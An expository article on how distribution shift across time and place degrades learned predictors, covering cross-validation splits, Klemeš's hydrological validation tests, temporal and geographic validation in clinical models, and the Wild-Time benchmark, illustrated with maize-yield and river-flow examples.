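# Distribution shift in time and in space: how it degrades learned predictors and how held-out splits separate the two

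## Predictors, distributions and held-out data

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a prediction rule and the data to which people apply it. For example, a company might fit a land-cover classifier to satellite images of one continent and sell it on another, or a hospital might keep using a risk score fitted to patients from ten years ago. Errors usually grow in such cases, and a change in either time or place can cause this. Separating the two causes requires test data that were not used to build the rule, and much of the research on distribution shift concerns how to choose those data.

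As a running example, suppose an agricultural ministry has maize records for 200 counties from 2000 to 2019, one per county and year. In each record, X is the inputs (monthly rainfall, July temperature, soil type and satellite-measured greenness) and Y is the yield in tonnes per hectare. A predictor is a function f, learned from such records, that estimates Y from X. The ministry wants estimates for 2025, and perhaps also for counties across the border that never kept records.

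### Scoring a predictor

A loss function L puts a price on each miss. For yields the usual choice is the squared error, (Y − f(X))². The expected error of a predictor is its average loss over records drawn from some distribution Q:

Err(f; Q) = E[L(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from Q.

The same f can have a small expected error in mild years and a large one in droughts, so an expected error means little without specifying the distribution Q.

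Since nobody knows Q exactly, analysts fit the predictor on a training set and estimate its average loss by computing the mean loss on a test set, which is made up of records kept out of the fitting. They often report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is in tonnes per hectare like the yield, or R², the share of the variance in yield that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the mean of the test yields, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

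A single split leaves part of the data unused for fitting and makes the score depend on which records happen to be held out. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into k parts (folds), usually at random, fits the predictor k times, each time leaving out one fold and scoring on it, and averages the k scores. These scores come from k slightly different predictors. Wang, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validation for Geospatial Data*, therefore distinguish the test error of the predictor fitted to one particular training set from the risk, which is the average test error over all the training sets that the same population might have supplied. Cross-validation estimates the risk. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, make the same distinction under other names and expect the two values to be close.

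Crop yields vary more between regions than within a region from year to year, and the differences between regions last. A predictor that reproduces these lasting differences can therefore score well overall and still miss a drought, as Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*. Across their more than 12,000 regions, every family of methods predicted differences between regions better than changes over the years. The methods had past yields from these regions to learn from, so the result isn't evidence that yields in new regions are easy to predict.

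### One family of distributions

P(X, Y | s, t) is the distribution of inputs X and yields Y in place s and year t. A county has only one official yield per year, so we can think of the distribution as covering the many fields in the county, or the seasons it might have had that year. Place and time index a single family of distributions.

*Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of datasets that change over the years, uses the time index alone: each timestamp has its own distribution, and the training and test distributions are weighted mixtures of these. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, index their data twice, by period and by the electricity customer or sensor that produced the series. Combining the mixture with the double index gives

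P_train(X, Y) = Σ λ(s, t) · P(X, Y | s, t),

where the weights λ add up to one and are zero for every county and year without records. The distribution in use is the same sum with different weights, which may fall on new places, new times or both. New weights alone do not make a shift. The members of the family must also differ, and *Wild-Time* explicitly allows neighbouring times to share one distribution.

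Each member splits into two factors, and a change can enter through either:

P(X, Y | s, t) = P(X | s, t) · P(Y | X, s, t).

Input shift, which much of the literature calls covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, dry summers become more common, but a dry summer reduces maize yield by as much as before. Relationship shift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X), as when a new hybrid yields a tonne more under the same rain and heat. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed, as when a blight makes failed fields more common but they look the same in satellite images as before.

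Definitions of concept shift and label shift vary between papers. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) limits concept shift to cases where P(X) stays the same, while Wang and colleagues require only that P(Y | X) differ. The broader definition is better for comparing places and years, because climate and farming practice tend to change together. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines label shift as any change in P(Y). *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) also requires P(X | Y) to stay the same, then relaxes that condition, using the example of a disease that becomes more or less common in some age groups while its symptoms at a given age stay the same.

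Label shift also changes P(Y | X). Suppose 80% of failed fields and 20% of healthy ones look brown in August. If one field in ten fails, a brown field has a 31% chance of being a failed one (0.08 out of 0.26). If blight raises the failure rate to three in ten without changing how failed fields look, the chance rises to 63% (0.24 out of 0.38). A predictor fitted before the blight will underestimate this chance.

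### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is the tendency of observations close in time or space to resemble each other. The usual measure, given in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (Rolf, 2023), is E[Z_i · Z_j] / (σ_i · σ_j), where Z_i and Z_j are a quantity's departures from its mean at places i and j, and σ_i and σ_j are their standard deviations. It is typically positive for nearby places and fades with distance. The same formula measures autocorrelation in time if i and j are years instead of places. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an antelope herd that is always about as large as it was the year before.

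Autocorrelation is a property of pairs of records, whereas shift is a difference between populations, so either can occur without the other. For example, two adjacent counties that get the same thunderstorms in a stable climate may have nearly identical records and no shift. Conversely, an agronomist could sample fields in two countries so sparsely that the fields' records are uncorrelated, and the two samples would still differ if only one country irrigates.

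Wang and colleagues simulated both situations on artificial landscapes of 60 by 60 cells. When they removed all autocorrelation but gave the test inputs a different mean or variance, a statistical test detected input shift in every run. When they made the inputs strongly autocorrelated and scattered the test points among the training points of one landscape, the statistical test detected a shift in at most 1% of runs.

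Finite data make this distinction less clear, though. In another set of runs, training and test landscapes were drawn separately from the same process. The test found no shift when autocorrelation was absent or short in range, but it reported a shift in a third of the runs when the range was 12 cells. A landscape that looks alike over long distances contains few independent samples of the underlying process, so two such landscapes can differ a good deal by chance.

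### Why a random split misleads

A simple example uses four years of records from two adjacent counties, East and West, and a deliberately crude predictor. For any new record, the predictor finds the training record with the nearest July temperature and predicts that record's yield.

| Year | East: July °C | East: yield | West: July °C | West: yield | Guess for West, East's record of that year in training | Guess for West, whole year held out |
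|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 2017 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 2018 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 26.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 2019 | 22.0 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

If a random draw puts East's four records in the training set and West's four in the test set, the predictor copies East's yield for the same year every time, and its average miss is 0.2 tonnes. If we instead hold out one whole year at a time and train on both counties' records from the other three, the average miss rises to 2.7 tonnes, although the training set is larger. Guessing the mean yield of the other three years would have missed by only 2.0 tonnes. No distribution shift is needed to explain the rise, since all four years could be draws from one unchanging climate. The random split gave a low error because July temperature identified the year, which let the predictor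 find the neighbouring county's yield for that year.

The figure of 0.2 is right if the ministry always learns East's yield before it needs West's, but it is badly wrong for next year's harvest. Correlation in the data does not by itself bias cross-validation. The estimate is unbiased if a future record has the same joint distribution with the training data as a held-out record has with the remaining folds. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, gave this criterion for squared error, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, showed that it holds for any loss.

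Their model of repeated measurements on the same entities and days carries over to counties and years:

Y = g(X) + u_s + v_t + noise.

Here u_s is a lasting effect of the county and v_t is an effect that one year has on all counties. Random folds normally leave some records of each county and each year in training, so a flexible predictor can learn both effects. In a new year, v_t is a fresh draw, so only u_s helps for a known county, and neither helps for a new one. If the inputs and the yields, each taken alone, have the same distribution in testing and in use, Yuval and Rosset's formula gives the bias under squared error. Cross-validation understates the error by twice the amount by which the covariance of prediction and outcome across the folds exceeds their covariance in use.

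How much a random split understates a predictor's error also depends on whether the inputs reveal which records are neighbours. Hornung and colleagues simulated clustered records and compared random folds with folds that kept each cluster whole. The random folds gave only slightly lower errors when all inputs varied freely within clusters, but often much lower errors when some input was constant within each cluster. Yield tables contain many such inputs. Soil type barely changes within a county, and a national fertiliser price is the same for every county in a year. Computing inputs from adjacent years can add to the problem. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026) warns that, under random splitting, lagged and rolling inputs carry information about the test year into the training set.

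Roberts and colleagues describe a subtler problem. If rainfall is correlated with unmeasured causes of herd size, a model's estimate of the effect of rainfall will include the effects of those causes. Random folds do not reveal the error because the same correlation is present in all of them.

*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (Asif, Asif and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. After getting an excellent score on a 414-row table of wheat and maize data, the team found that a join with a temperature file had made each crop-year appear nine times, so there were only 46 independent observations. On the 414 rows, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, reached an R² of 0.994 with random folds and −0.20 with whole years held out. After the team merged the copies, the two figures were 0.54 and 0.24.

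The same team found almost no inflation in a panel of wheat yields from 36 districts over 13 seasons. XGBoost had an RMSE of 0.240 tonnes per hectare with random folds and 0.258 with whole seasons held out, while a plain district mean had 0.263 and 0.261. District identity accounted for 85% of the variance in that panel and the season for under 7%, so a neighbour's yield in the same season added little information. Random splitting overstates accuracy only when neighbouring data points carry information that the predictor will not have in later use.

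Distribution shift can also make a random split misleading, even when the data contain no near-copies. Suppose the records are all independent and farmers switch in 2020 to a hybrid that yields a tonne more in the same weather. Random folds of the 2000–2019 records still give a fair estimate of the expected error on P_train, but predictions for 2025 are a tonne too low because that distribution no longer holds. A larger sample of the old years would only make the estimate of the old error more precise. An analyst can deal with near-copies by splitting the existing records differently, for instance by holding out whole years, or spatial blocks with a buffer around them, but no split of the old records can reveal the effect of the hybrid.

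A theorem by Wang and colleagues covers both near-copies and input shift with one condition. Cross-validation is asymptotically unbiased if the distribution of the test inputs given the training inputs is the same as the distribution of each held-out fold's inputs given those of the other folds. For Gaussian inputs, the means and variances must match, which rules out input shift, and the covariances must match too, which rules out held-out points having close neighbours in the training folds that test points will lack. The theorem assumes that the relationship between X and Y stays constant, so it does not cover relationship shift.

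Field data usually have both problems at once. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026), a study of sub-Saharan Africa, found that R² was 0.22 to 0.38 higher under random cross-validation within countries than when a whole country was held out. It calls the difference inflation, but it also reports that yields in Nigeria and Rwanda are distributed quite differently from those in the pooled training countries, and that results were worse for countries whose yield distributions differed more from the others. This suggests that shift also reduces accuracy in new countries, so the difference is not only inflation. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, saw a similar fall with simulated maize yields, from an R² of 0.82 under random folds to 0.40 when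 both the region and the year were new. Some of that fall must come from the loss of near-copies and some may come from unfamiliar climates, but two scores are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

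## Shift in time only, in space only, and in both

In the maize test of Sweet and colleagues, the region and the year were both new. This is one of four cases, since a record's place and year can each be either new or seen in training. Let D be the set of county-years (s, t) whose yields are in the training set. A county is seen if D contains it in any year, and a year is seen if D contains it for any county. All other counties and years are new.

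| Combination | The ministry's maize yields | River flow |
|---|---|---|
| Seen place, seen time | Filling in 2008 for a county whose office lost that year's return | Filling a gap in one gauge's record while other gauges kept working |
| Seen place, new time | Forecasting 2025 in the 200 counties | Forecasting floods on a gauged river |
| New place, seen time | Reconstructing 2000–2019 across the border | Estimating past flows on a river without a gauge, to size a dam |
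| New place, new time | Forecasting 2025 across the border | Projecting the future flow of a river without a gauge |

A record in the first row is still absent from D. The training set has other years from that county and other counties from that year, but not that county-year pair.

A place or time counts as seen only if the training data include outcomes from it. Rainfall maps and satellite images may cover the counties across the border, but without yields the predictor cannot learn how harvests there respond to the weather. A single year of yields is enough for a county to count as seen. Krysanova, Donnelly and colleagues (2018), in *How the performance of hydrological models relates to credibility of projections*, note that hydrologists often test one model in several river basins but mostly refit it in each. Once they refit the model in a basin, that basin counts as seen.

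A new place or time also need not have a shifted distribution. Distribution shift is temporal at a seen place and a new time, spatial at a new place and a seen time, and joint when both are new. If 2025 has the same distribution as the training years, forecasting it involves no shift, though it may still be harder than filling in 2008 because the predictor has no 2025 yields to copy. In the earlier example of East and West, predicting West from East's records of the same years involved a new place and a seen time. Holding out whole years made the place seen and the time new, and the average miss grew more than tenfold, an increase that can be explained without any shift.

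### Klemeš's hierarchy of tests

Hydrologists needed these distinctions early, because many rivers have no gauge and planners worry about floods larger than any on record. A hydrological model computes a river's flow from rainfall and other inputs, usually for one catchment, the area that drains into the river. Modellers calibrate it by adjusting its parameters until the computed flow matches the measured flow, then validate it on other measurements. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, arranged the validation tests in a hierarchy, from easy modelling tasks to hard ones, so that each test would resemble the model's practical use. He claimed no originality, describing the scheme as an organised set of standard techniques.

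| Test | Calibrate on | Validate on |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of a catchment's record | The rest of that record |
| Proxy-basin | Catchment X | Catchment Y, then the reverse |
| Differential split-sample | Dry years in a catchment | Wet years in the same catchment |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Dry years in X | Wet years in Y, then the reverse |

Refsgaard (2007), in *Hydrological Modelling and River Basin Management*, explains that a modeller who expects a wetter climate should calibrate on dry years and validate on wet ones, and that similar tests are possible for changes in land use or groundwater pumping. The proxy-basin test is for a catchment that has no gauge. The modeller picks two gauged catchments in the same region, calibrates the model on each, and validates it on the other. The model has a basic level of credibility for the ungauged catchment only if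 both results are acceptable and similar.

Klemeš's hierarchy classifies tests by place and conditions, whereas the four combinations classify them by place and time. The split-sample test and the differential split-sample test both use a seen place and a new time, but they differ in whether the new period resembles the old one. In an ordinary split-sample test, the weather of the validation years may be a new sample from the same climate, in which case there is no shift. In the differential test, the modeller deliberately creates an input shift. A good score on ten unseen but ordinary years therefore does not show how a model will perform in a drought.

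The proxy-basin test does not specify which years the test data should cover. *Methodology for construction, calibration and validation of a national hydrological model* (2003), on a model of Denmark, describes the split-sample test as "another period" and the proxy-basin test as "another area". Data from another area can cover the same years as the training data or different ones. A modeller who wants to measure the effect of the change in place has to state which, because using different years also introduces a change in time.

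Data from another place can also substitute for data from a future time. Krysanova and colleagues report a recommendation to test models on proxies for the future climate, which can be past periods that resembled it or other locations that already have it. Moving to another location changes the soil and terrain along with the climate, so a poor score there doesn't necessarily mean that the model will fail when the climate changes at the original location.

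### What early applications found

*Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (Refsgaard and Knudsen, 1996) applied the scheme to three catchments in Zimbabwe when few hydrologists had used it. The paper compared three models. NAM is a lumped model, which treats a catchment as a single unit. MIKE SHE is a distributed model, which applies physical equations at the points of a grid. WATBAL falls between the two.

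For two of the catchments, the modellers began with a blind simulation, using no flow data from the catchment. They set the parameters from field data and from the values that had worked in the first catchment. They then received one year of flow data, and finally data for the full calibration period of four to five years. In all cases they validated on an independent period. Rainfall in the area varies so much between years that they could also calibrate on a dry period and validate on a wet one, or the reverse.

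With at least one year of calibration data, all three models performed equally well. Without any calibration data, the distributed models did marginally better. Detailed maps of soil, vegetation and terrain therefore helped only in new places, and only slightly. Refsgaard concludes that one to three years of flow measurements are enough to justify a lumped model, even where the climate input varies considerably. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only three catchments and each model had its own experienced team, so differences in skill between the teams could have masked differences between the models.

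*Comparison of Rainfall-Runoff Modelling Techniques in Small Forested Catchments* (Donnelly, 1997) reports a different result for changed conditions. Donnelly ran all four tests on two catchments of 19.8 and 38.3 hectares east of Vancouver, British Columbia, using 52 storms. Two of the models were lumped, and the third, TOPMODEL, used a map of the terrain. For the split-sample and proxy-basin tests, Donnelly calibrated on 26 storms, validated on the other 26, and found no statistically significant difference between the models. For the differential test, Donnelly ranked the storms by runoff volume, dropped the middle six, calibrated on the small storms and validated on the large ones. TOPMODEL was now significantly better than both lumped models in both catchments. In the fourth test, with a new catchment and larger storms, it was significantly better in only one catchment.

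An analyst who ran only the split-sample test would have concluded that the choice of model did not matter. But the proxy-basin test was mild, since both catchments lie in the same research forest and have similar climate, soil and trees. The differential test ranked storms by runoff, which selects on the outcome. If two storms bring equal rain, the one that produces more runoff is more likely to end up in the validation set, so the relationship between rain and runoff can differ between the two sets even if the catchment never changed. Ranking the storms by rainfall would have avoided this problem.

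Klemeš regarded passing all of his tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. According to Krysanova and colleagues, many later studies found that models perform worse when the climate of the test period contrasts with that of the calibration period. They recommend the differential test for any model that will project the effects of climate change, and complain that modellers rarely apply such requirements rigorously. Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. Refsgaard gives the example of contamination from buried radioactive waste over the next thousands of years, for which no suitable test data exist. In his view, a model that lacks such data can still be useful, but nobody should call it validated.

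### Temporal and geographic validation in medicine

In medical research, internal validation uses patients from the population that supplied the training data, and external validation uses new patients, usually from another time or place. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, define temporal validation as a test on patients from the same location at a different point in time, and geographic validation as a test on patients from a different location. Temporal validation therefore tests a seen place at a new time. Geographic validation, like the proxy-basin test, does not restrict the time period, so a test at another hospital ten years later would qualify even though both the place and the time are new.

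Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found a further term, domain validation, which means testing a model in a different clinical setting, such as general practice when the training patients came from specialist care. Like Klemeš's differential tests, it focuses on changed conditions, and conditions can differ even between nearby places. In one study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of the patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres.

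Some of the guidance calls temporal validation a weak form of external validation, and domain validation the strongest. This ranking reflects how much passing each test proves, and errors over time can still be large, as they were for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

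The model's c-statistic did not decline systematically over those years. The c-statistic is the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, so it measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its predicted risks are right on average. A temporal validation that reported only the c-statistic would have missed the problem.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is simply "validated", because patient populations and the ways of measuring predictors and outcomes vary between hospitals and change over time. When one model of deaths from COVID-19 was tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries, the number of deaths was on average 0.65 times the number predicted. For a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could not know whether it would overestimate or underestimate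 the risk.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on this strict standard, which is open to the objection that no model could ever meet it, because no finite set of tests can guarantee future performance. The paper says that good results at tens of locations would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. It recommends that researchers measure how much performance varies across places and years, that hospitals run a local study before adopting a model, and that users keep monitoring it. Refsgaard takes much the same position in hydrology, where some of his colleagues had argued that validating models was impossible. He accepts validation as long as the claim covers only the places, times and types of application that the tests support. Binuya and colleagues found no consensus on how many validations are enough, which is unsurprising if the answer depends on where people will use the model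 next.

### Hard cases

The four combinations depend on the choice of units, such as counties or fields for space and years or days for time, and on what the analyst means by a place. Some cases fit them badly. The analyst can settle these cases by naming the prediction domain, the set of places and times for which people will make predictions, and then choosing test data that are as far from the training data as that domain is.

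**A missing year inside the training period.** Suppose the ministry lost every record from 2011. D then contains no yield from that year, so 2011 is a new time even though it lies within the training period. The definition fits this case awkwardly because the predictor has data from both sides of the gap. If a new hybrid was spreading gradually, the yields of 2010 and 2012 show roughly how far it had spread by 2011, but there are no later yields to help with 2025. The effect of the year's own weather is unknown in both cases. Holding out single years from the middle of the record is a fair test for filling gaps. Donnelly likewise suggests the split-sample test for filling in missing flow data, provided that the missing events are similar in size to the calibration events. A ministry that wants forecasts for 2025 should test on years that come after all of the training years.

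**A new weather station beside an old one.** A station that opens 300 metres from an existing one formally counts as a new place because it has no records, but the old station's data may describe it almost perfectly. The new station may also have a different instrument. The definition of a new place has no minimum distance, and it would be hard to set one. Refsgaard reports that a model validated for the flow out of a whole catchment often did much worse at sites inside it. If a weather service plans to add stations among its existing ones, it can test interpolation in space by holding out individual stations scattered across the network. Before extending its predictions to a region without stations, it should hold out whole regions.

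When a hospital changes its record system, its later patients come from a place seen in training but at a new time, so any resulting shift is temporal. Yet the cause is a decision that took effect on one date, and the new records may differ from the old ones as much as another hospital's would. This casts doubt on the idea that place and time together account for everything that matters.

Van Calster and colleagues give an example of a predictor that depended strongly on such details, a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-ray images. Its c-statistic was 0.78 on a random test set. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight and similar characteristics, it fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital processes, including the model of scanner, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A new scanner could therefore make such a predictor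 much less accurate even if the location stayed the same.

If the predictor will be used only at this hospital from now on, the test patients must come from after the switch in record systems, even if there are few of them. A company that sells its predictor to many hospitals could instead treat the record system as a third index, alongside place and time, and hold out all the data from some systems.

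Suppose a shipping company fits a predictor of fuel use to its vessels' Atlantic voyages and then sends one of them to the Indian Ocean. Only the time is new if place means the ship, but both time and place are new if place means the ship's position. The two meanings coincide for a fixed object such as an electricity meter, but here the company has to choose between them. It should hold out routes if it wants to predict its present fleet's fuel use on new routes, or ships if it wants to predict the fuel use of newly bought ships on familiar routes. One ship's log is also a poor basis for separating the effects of time and position, because the ship is in only one position at any hour. Records from several ships over the same period would help.

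**A season absent from training.** Donnelly's 52 storms came from 1985 to 1992, but all of them fell between October and April. Donnelly left out the warmer months because evaporation would have dried the soil between storms. A storm in July 1990 would therefore count as new in time if the unit is the month of the year, but not if it is the year. The missing summers don't matter for predicting only winter floods, but predicting summer storms as well involves a change of conditions in Klemeš's sense, and testing the model for that requires data from summer storms. Winter storms on unusually dry soil might have been a rough substitute, but Donnelly had removed eight storms because their soil was so dry.

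## How the passage of time degrades a predictor

Once the ministry has fitted a predictor to the 2000–2019 maize records, the predictor stays the same. If its errors are larger in 2025, then the farms, the weather, the way officials record them, or the way farmers respond to the forecasts must have changed.

### What changes over time

The mix of inputs can change over time. Much of the research uses American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell whether a portrait shows a boy or a girl. Hairstyles, clothes and glasses changed over the century, so many later portraits look unlike any in the training data of a classifier fitted to portraits from before 1970. This shift raises the average error only if the predictor is less accurate on the inputs that have become more common.

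Whether this counts as input shift also depends on what the predictor uses. Someone looking at a whole portrait from 1975 could usually still tell a boy from a girl, so P(Y | X) has hardly changed when X is the whole portrait. For a classifier that relies mainly on hair length, the relationship between its input and the label has changed, because many boys had long hair by then.

The relationship between the full input and the label can also change. *Wild-Time* gives the example of the phrase "neural network attack" in the titles of research preprints. The phrase used to be popular mainly in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A classifier that learned from the early titles will keep assigning papers with this phrase to security.

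Base rates change too. For *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected tweets by American politicians and trained language models to identify each author's party. In 2015 Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. As with the blighted maize fields, a classifier trained before the change will underestimate the chance of the outcome that has become more common, in this case that the author is a Democrat. Over five years, F1 on this task, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell by as much as 40 points. The wording of political tweets also changed, and the study did not try to separate the causes.

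Sometimes only the measurement changes. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) notes that tweets from 2018 are longer and mention more people, places and organisations because Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017. Physical instruments change more slowly, and *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to building and maintaining machine-learning systems, lists ageing sensors among the reasons a model in use gets worse.

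Finally, people may react to the predictions. Agarwal and Nenkova cite spam detection, where using a filter causes the language of spam to change. The reaction can also be benign. Suppose the ministry sends irrigation pumps to every county with a forecast of crop failure, and the harvests there recover. The forecasts now look wrong because the ministry acted on them, and a predictor retrained on these records may learn that drought does little harm in those counties.

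Growing errors alone do not show which of these mechanisms is causing them. *Wild-Time* describes a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual incidence in 2013. More searches by healthy people or a change in how the search engine suggests queries could have caused this overestimate.

### Gradual, sudden and recurring change

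If the ministry never retrains its predictor and plots the error against the time since training, the shape of the curve depends on how the data distribution changes.

Under gradual change, the curve climbs in small steps. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, define it as a sequence of distributions Q_t in which neighbours never differ by more than a fixed amount:

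0 ≤ d(Q_t, Q_{t+1}) ≤ ε,

where d is some measure of the difference between two distributions. One possible choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, the expected error can then rise by at most B·ε per period, and by at most m·B·ε over m periods.

A sudden change produces a step in the error curve: error is flat until the date of the change, then jumps to a higher level and stays there. The jump comes at a fixed calendar date, so predictors trained up to different years reach it at different ages. If a new hybrid arrives everywhere in 2015, a predictor trained up to 2010 fails at age five and one trained up to 2013 fails at age two. Averaging the curves of many such predictors by age smooths the steps into a slope that looks like gradual decay.

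*Wild-Time* left out a dataset on how strongly candidate drugs bind to proteins because the data changed suddenly. With training data from 2013–2016, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.36 on the following years, compared with 0.72 when the training data came from all years. Most of this drop had appeared by 2017, the first test year. A sudden change in the compounds being measured would explain that, but so would a lack of near-copies of the test compounds in the training data, if related compounds tend to enter the database in the same year.

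Recurring change makes a predictor's error rise and fall. A predictor fitted to winter data may get worse until midsummer and then recover without retraining, so someone who stops testing in July would mistake a seasonal effect for lasting decay. One-off disruptions can have a similar effect. *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management* (2018) mentions holidays and stock-market drops, after which the old patterns return. A predictor retrained only on the latest data may no longer capture those patterns. The paper proposes retraining on a sample in which older records become exponentially rarer but do not disappear.

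Real curves are often hard to classify. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) tracked malware detectors trained on data from successive periods. By October, the oldest, trained on data from July and early August, caught only 60–75% of malicious files, while those trained on September data caught over 95%. But on one of the two datasets the decline was not steady, and even old detectors caught more than 80% in a test week at the end of November. Older kinds of malware may have returned, or that week's files may have been easy for any detector.

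### The matrix of training and test periods

To distinguish an ageing predictor from a difficult test period, analysts train several predictors with different training cutoffs and test each on several periods. The scores form a matrix in which M_ij is the score on period j of the predictor trained up to period i. Forward-chaining splits fill in the cells with j > i, where the test period comes after the training data.

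In this invented example for the ministry, the scores are RMSEs in tonnes per hectare. The predictor's error is 0.5 in an ordinary year and 0.9 in the drought of 2018, and each year since its cutoff adds 0.1 to either figure.

| Trained up to | Tested on 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (drought) | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2016 | | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2017 | | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
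| 2018 | | | | 0.6 |

Each row follows one predictor as it ages. The predictor in the top row aged at the same rate throughout, but the drought makes it look as if it broke down in 2018 and then partly recovered. The 2019 column compares four predictors on the same test data, so the drought doesn't affect the comparison, and performance worsens by 0.1 per year of age. Luu and colleagues fixed the test period for this reason, and interpreted each difference as the regret from not having training data from the test period.

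They then summarised each task by the slope of a line fitted to these differences. F1 fell by 7.7 points per year of mismatch for identifying a politician's party, but by only 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. The fit also includes models trained on data from after the test period, so the slope averages the drop in performance from training data that are too old with the drop from data that are too new.

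Agarwal and Nenkova argue that testing on a fixed period shows only whether newer training data would help, not whether a predictor gets worse over time. They call the change in a predictor's score on later test data temporal deterioration, and the gain from training on newer data temporal domain adaptation. They measured both on four English-language tasks, including finding names in tweets and classifying newspaper articles. With pretrained language models, some tasks showed no deterioration, yet newer training data improved the scores on every task.

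These findings are compatible. If every harvest in the example were 0.1 easier to predict than the one before, the top row would be flat even though each year of age still added 0.1 to the error. A ministry that needs to keep its errors below some limit would look at the rows, and would use the columns to decide whether to pay for retraining.

If the predictors compared in a column are each trained on all the data up to their cutoff, the newer ones also have more data, which may explain part of their advantage. Both language studies therefore trained each model on a single period and kept the periods about equal in size.

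Pretraining complicates the comparison further, since a language model's pretraining data may include text from the test years even when the model is fine-tuned only on older examples. Agarwal and Nenkova found dramatic deterioration when they replaced the pretrained word representations with random ones. They also tested whether the overlap in dates between the pretraining and test data explained the difference, and concluded that this was unlikely.

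A third way to read the matrix is to average all cells with the same lag between training and test:

F(ℓ) = mean over i of M_{i, i+ℓ}.

*Drift Happens* calls this a forgetting curve and says it separates temporal distance from the difficulty of any single period. The separation is only partial, because different lags average over different test years. In the ministry's matrix, the curve runs 0.70, 0.83, 1.00, 0.90. It rises unevenly and then falls, although the true effect of age is an increase of exactly 0.1 a year.

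### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* appeared in 2022, when most benchmarks of distribution shift compared separate domains or used artificially altered images. It collected five datasets with six tasks in which the data changed naturally over the years. In its main protocol, the analyst picks a split time t_s, trains on all data with t ≤ t_s, and compares the mean and worst scores over the later periods with the score on held-out examples from the training years. A second protocol moves the cutoff forward step by step and tests on the next few periods each time, which gives a matrix of scores by cutoff and test period.

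| Task | Years covered | Score on training years | Score on later years | Score on later years after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 94.57 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 57.80 |
| Readmission to hospital | 2008–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 57.18 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 91.00 |
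| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 78.11 |
| Subject of a preprint from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 52.12 |

Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where they are the c-statistic times 100. For the portraits, accuracy fell from 97.99% in the training years (1930 to 1970) to 79.50% in later years, and was 63% in the worst year.

*Wild-Time* gives the average drop as 20%, but the six pairs of scores in the table give a mean fall of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. Even this lower figure overstates what a typical predictor would lose, because *Wild-Time* accepted only datasets with a substantial fall, and for each one it tried a range of split years and kept the year with the largest gap. Those choices are reasonable for a benchmark meant to test remedies, but they make it a poor guide to how fast predictors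 decay in general.

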